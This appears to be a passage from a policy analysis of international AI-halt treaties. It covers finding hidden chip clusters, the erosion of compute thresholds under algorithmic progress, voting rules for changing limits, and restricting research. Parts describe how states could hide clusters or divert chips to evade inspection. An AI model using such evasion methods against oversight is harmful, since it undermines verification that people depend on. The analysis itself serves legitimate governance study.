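Scher and colleagues rate each search method by the size of cluster it can find, and they give satellites no role at 100 H100-equivalents or below. For clusters this small, they rely mainly on governments' domestic powers. A government can make reporting compulsory, compare the reports with sales records, question the technicians who build data centres, and send police to suspicious addresses. It can also buy chips from small owners, or offer them subsidised electricity if they move their chips to a monitored building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that suppliers of other specialised data centre equipment have useful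 documents.

These methods should work fairly well against private owners. A start-up with 100 H100s has about $3 million worth of equipment, invoices for it, and employees who could report it. Few such companies would have much reason to risk prosecution, since they could legally keep using the chips remotely after they move.

If the government itself is cheating, the officials responsible for finding a hidden site would be helping to hide it, so Scher and colleagues would let foreign inspectors check samples of the sales records, interview people in the industry and visit places that use unusual amounts of power. They argue that even a classified programme has probably bought chips from a traceable seller at some point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the design of declared data centres, as the IAEA does for nuclear plants, to make sure they have no hidden rooms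 for extra chips. Challenge inspections are the strongest tool for undeclared buildings, though the United States and China could each veto one on its own territory.

Scher and colleagues also rate whistleblowers as very useful to international inspectors for clusters of every size down to 16. That seems optimistic for the smallest clusters. If each person who knows about a secret site has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a site known to 200 people has an 87 per cent chance of being reported that year, but a site known to 10 people has only about a 10 per cent chance.

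Tracking new chips would improve inspectors' odds over time. If every new chip goes to a monitored facility, the owner of a secret cluster cannot replace chips that wear out. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. Scher and colleagues do not think tracking new chips is enough by itself. The danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so it remains even if they become a tiny share of the world's total.

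### Starting with the largest clusters

An appendix to the MIRI draft describes a phased alternative to the single 120-day deadline for registering clusters. Governments would bring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to deal with the rest.

The largest clusters come first because they could break the training limits fastest and are the easiest to find. They also hold most of the chips, so Scher and colleagues estimate from data on existing clusters that most of the world's AI chips would be registered within days, even though most clusters would not. Large data centres could keep running while inspectors installed their equipment. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to secure buildings later, and international inspectors would accompany the major transfers.

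Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a phased start gives states more opportunity to hide chips. It also leaves small clusters unmonitored for a long time. In two years, a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents could finish six runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, all illegal from the start, before its owner had to register the hardware. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring every owner to report on the first day and phasing only the inspections and moves. The appendix seems to intend this, since it requires all owners of covered clusters to report to their own governments on day 1.

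### Choosing between a high floor and a low one

Negotiators could instead require declarations only for sites that other countries can find. Scher and colleagues mention a precedent, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were difficult to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for decades. If the threshold for declaring a site were high, developers might respond in the same way, by building sites just below it.

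In one year, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as Vladimir Nesov assumes Anthropic used to train Claude Fable 5. It would exceed the licensing threshold in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* within two weeks, which helps explain why both plans set their lowest hardware limits well below 10,000 H100-equivalents. Enforcing those limits would also require more than satellites.

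A low threshold covers far more of the dangerous work, but other countries have to trust the government that enforces it. Even an honest government would struggle to prove that its territory contains no secret cluster of 100 chips, and a rival that suspected one might build its own.

A treaty could partly solve this by setting separate levels for declarations and inspections, as the chemical schedules do. An AI treaty could make 16 H100-equivalents the legal limit for private owners, enforced by their own governments, and concentrate international searches on larger sites. The size of the sites inspectors must be able to find depends on where the treaty sets the training ban. If the ban starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors who can find every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents would have about three years to discover an illegal run on a smaller one. Under MIRI's ban, they would need to find every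 cluster above about 32 H100-equivalents to have even one year.

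## How the tiers would be changed as AI methods improve

A limit fixed in FLOP gets weaker every year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose a capability takes T₀ operations to train today, and the compute it needs falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a limit that still blocks it can be no higher than

T(t) = T₀ / gᵗ

Scher and colleagues take g to be 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 6. The table shows how far MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to keep blocking the same capability. It also shows how long an unsupervised cluster of 16 H100s would take to complete a run of that size at the speed MIRI assumes.

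| Years passed | Limit needed if g = 3 | Time on 16 H100s | Limit needed if g = 6 | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 14 hours |

MIRI's two main training compute thresholds differ by a factor of 100. If better methods divide the compute needed to reach a given capability by g each year, they will reduce it by a factor of 100 in ln 100 / ln g years, which is about 4.2 years if g is 3 and 2.6 years if g is 6. After that, unless the thresholds are lowered, a developer could use a run that needs no approval to build a model that now takes a prohibited run.

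Scher and colleagues point out that the size of the clusters inspectors must monitor would shrink at the same rate. With g at 3, a single H100 could do the work of today's 16 after about two and a half years, and one high-end gaming card could do it after a little over three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per dollar also grows about 1.3-fold a year. A training run at MIRI's limit cost roughly $700,000 in 2025. With both trends, the same capability would cost about $2,300 after 4.2 years.

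### Estimating the rate

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked how much compute it took in different years to match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. By 2019 it took 1/44 of the original compute, so efficiency had improved about 1.7-fold a year. But according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the estimated pace could change about tenfold depending on whether the chosen performance level is easy or hard to reach.

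MIRI's figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of language models, also led by Anson Ho. For the newer estimate, Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the benefit of extra compute, and b the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. Three families of LLaMA models gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

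g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This number is uncertain because the value of k is based on twelve models, and small errors in k have large effects because it is in the exponent. Taken separately, the three families imply gains of 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the range is 1 to 50 once statistical error is included. The limit would never have to move if g were 1, while MIRI's hundredfold gap would close in 14 months if g were 50.

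Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, and got about 9. That may be the better figure for a treaty, since one unusually efficient developer is enough to defeat a ban.

Their method assumes that g is the same at every scale. They acknowledge that compute needs might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, in which case a low limit like MIRI's would erode more slowly than the table suggests. On the other hand, their estimate excludes distilled models, and distillation is one of the least compute-intensive ways to give a small model the abilities of a large one.

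The same data suggest that a cap that was never revised would slow progress by a little less than half. With compute held constant, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on the data's scale, while the frontier has been rising by 0.55.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

These estimates all describe the past, and the pace may have changed since. Staff from the evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

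Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate of the speedup as 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

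METR measured how fast capability rises, not how fast compute needs fall, so its figure can't be used directly in the formula. But efficiency gains compound, so if methods improved twice as fast, g would be squared. A g of 3 would become 9, closing MIRI's hundredfold gap in 2.1 years, and a g of 6 would become 36, closing it in 1.3 years. A treaty that restricted research might prevent such a speedup. Anthropic's pace also depends on research compute that few others have.

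The finding also calls into question the MIRI draft's decision to let people go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues justified this partly on the grounds that the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. They warned that inference would also have to be controlled if AI could automate a substantial part of AI development. If METR is roughly right, Anthropic's models may already be close to that point. A treaty that copied the 2025 text in 2027 would let models that can help improve training methods keep running in ordinary data centres.

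### Who can move the limits

Miotti would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold. Neither article on reviews specifies how many states must agree to a change. If states later created the treaty's international agency, it would adjust both thresholds itself. Until then, a limit would have to last a year between meetings, so delegates would need to set it a factor of g below the level they considered dangerous.

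The MIRI draft allows much faster changes. The Director-General of its technical body can immediately alter the FLOP thresholds, the size of covered clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto. The clause leaves open whether the Director-General could reissue a lapsed change. It is also unclear whether a member could veto a change before the thirty days were up, since another clause gives each member a general veto over the technical body's decisions.

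*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the draft on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thirty-day power but a very different council.

| Rule | MIRI draft | Book-website version |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | United States and China at first | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
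| Keeping an emergency change after thirty days | Consensus | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority vote after 24 hours |
| Exceptions for large training runs | Either member can veto | Two-thirds of the council |
| Amending the articles | Consensus of the council | Every party must accept, or none may object within 90 days to a change the council recommends |

Ten members make a quorum on the website's council, so six votes could be enough to lower a threshold. The United States and China could both vote against a limit on their own companies and lose. Under the MIRI draft they could not be outvoted, but every other state is bound by limits on which it has no vote. Those states can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. Over three years, compute needs would fall 27-fold if g is 3 and 216-fold if it is 6. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval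 between conferences may have to be shorter.

### Speed and consent

Gradual improvement in AI methods doesn't call for emergency powers, because negotiators can allow for it in advance. In thirty days, it reduces the compute needed by about 9 per cent if g is 3 and 14 per cent if g is 6. Sudden jumps are harder to plan for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After another jump of that size, a training run just below the threshold of MIRI's ban could match one that previously took 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B.

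The technical body would first have to notice that AI methods had improved. Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data whether their capability scale could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, and found that detection usually took two to three months. When they simulated steady progress, the method raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. Under a halt, there would also be fewer new models to test. The Director-General might lose months by waiting for good evidence, but would often lower the limits unnecessarily by acting on every alarm. In either case, the council would have to vote within thirty days.

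A fixed limit gets looser as AI methods improve, so a government that uses the consensus rule to veto a reduction achieves much the same as one that wins a vote to relax the limit. This weakens Scher and colleagues' defense of the rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. Delay also loosens them. The Novichok amendment to the chemical schedules took nearly 20 months from proposal to effect, and over that period the compute needed for a given capability would fall about sixfold at the lower rate and twentyfold at the higher one.

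Majority voting stops a single state from blocking changes to the limits, but it can bind states to changes they oppose. A country whose parliament ratified a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP could be bound to one at 10²² a few weeks later, and companies that had planned around the old figure could face criminal penalties. A state that objected could withdraw, but only after giving twelve months' notice and losing its large clusters.

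Drafters could ease this conflict by having the treaty lower its limits by a fixed factor each year unless the council decided, based on tests, that methods had not improved. States would then consent to the whole schedule of reductions when they signed, and no state could loosen the treaty by vetoing later reductions. The drawback is that a single member could keep the limits tightening by blocking the council's decision, even if the restrictions on research worked perfectly. If the limits fell by a factor of 3 each year, the ban's threshold would reach the bottom of MIRI's supervised tier in a little over four years.

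### Models and chips that were legal yesterday

Lowering the limit would affect existing models very differently under the two treaties. Miotti's ban covers possession, so if states lowered the limit to 10²³ FLOP, anyone with a copy of Llama 3 8B would hold a prohibited system. States would lower the limit because new methods get more out of each operation, but Llama 3 8B was trained in 2024 without those methods, so it would be no more dangerous than before.

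MIRI's limits apply to training, so a reduction would not affect finished models, which fits the reason for the reduction better than covering them would. Runs in progress are harder to handle. If a developer had completed 4 × 10²³ of an approved 8 × 10²³ FLOP when the ban dropped to 3.3 × 10²³, the run would already be over the new limit, and neither the training article nor the emergency clause contains a transitional rule. The developer might have to stop at once, then learn thirty days later that the council had rejected the change.

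Owners of chips would face the same uncertainty. If the technical body reduced the size of a covered cluster from 16 H100s to 8, a laboratory with 12 would have to move them to a declared facility. The draft gives owners 120 days from the start of the agreement but sets no period for clusters covered by a later change. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take chips under its power to take private property for public purposes, which requires it to compensate owners. If the threshold kept falling, the government might have to take and pay for chips repeatedly, each time from more and smaller owners.

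Lowering a threshold also does not improve detection. Satellites reliably find only sites hundreds of times larger than MIRI's current proposed limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that it is easier to divert chips in transit when a violation requires fewer of them. If the limit kept falling, it would eventually cover consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and consider it morally undesirable to try.

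### Slowing the erosion by restricting research

MIRI's draft therefore tries to reduce g as well as T. Its restrictions on research are meant to stop gradual improvements in training methods, sudden advances like the transformer, and different approaches to AI that might need little compute. Scher and colleagues consider the last two especially dangerous for the treaty. A breakthrough might make the limits fail without the warning that steady progress gives.

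For MIRI's hundredfold gap to last through a 20-year halt, the restrictions would have to stop about 80 per cent of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, if g would otherwise be 3, and 87 per cent if it would otherwise be 6. If they stopped half of progress, the gap would last 8.4 years instead of 4.2 at the lower rate, and 5.1 instead of 2.6 at the higher one.

One objection to such rules is that they would suppress a lot of harmless science. Scher and colleagues reply that restrictions can be narrow enough to do negligible damage outside AI, though perhaps not within it. The paper's restrictions on training methods cover only large gains in general-purpose systems. The website version is broader. It covers any improvement in the methods used for frontier models that makes AI more capable or makes its development or use more efficient, which could include a way to run an existing chatbot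 on less electricity. It also covers all research into AI beyond machine learning.

Enforcement is also difficult because a few people can do research without a conspicuous building. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also offer other jobs, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists. Most researchers want to obey the law, and a ban on funding and publication would deter many of them.

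This answer is fairly convincing for large, organised projects but weaker, as Scher and colleagues concede, for small groups working on unfamiliar approaches. It also depends on people doing the research. If AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, tracking a few thousand employees would miss much of the work, and inspectors would also have to examine what AI agents were doing in monitored data centres.

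The historical evidence is mixed. Scher and colleagues cite American arms-export rules, which held back private work on cryptography until 1996. However, an attempt to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm failed. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA, but they chose those limits themselves and expected them to be temporary.

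Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that tracking researchers and centralising chips could help authoritarian governments. They think the current path is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency. Their argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that they think unlikely.

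### Raising the limits and ending the halt

Limits might also need to rise if the technical body's tests showed that models in the supervised tier were weaker than expected, or if safety research made larger models acceptable. Under the MIRI draft, the council could then raise a threshold by consensus. In this case the veto favours caution, because either government can use it to keep the ban in place. A treaty could therefore require consensus to raise a limit but only a majority to lower one, though neither version of MIRI's draft does so.

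Scher and colleagues suggest that ending the halt altogether should require both a good record in alignment research and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might add conditions on unemployment, the concentration of power and international stability. None of these conditions comes with a test, and Miotti's demand for compelling evidence of safety is equally open to interpretation. Governments could disagree for years about whether the same safety research was enough.

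Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem, or may not be trustworthy enough to be given the work. They grant that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that can last longer in case five years isn't enough.

Raising a limit in tenfold steps would let the technical body test the new models before each further increase. According to the relation Ho and colleagues fitted, each step would add about 0.4 units of capability, equal to about eight months of progress at the frontier. Raising the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP all at once would add about 1.2 units, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and any improvements in methods made during the halt would raise capability further.

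Governments could also end the halt out of fear. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger that a secret project will build superintelligence against the danger of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves. As methods improve, a secret project needs fewer chips and becomes harder to rule out, so the pressure to cancel could grow even if every government were complying.
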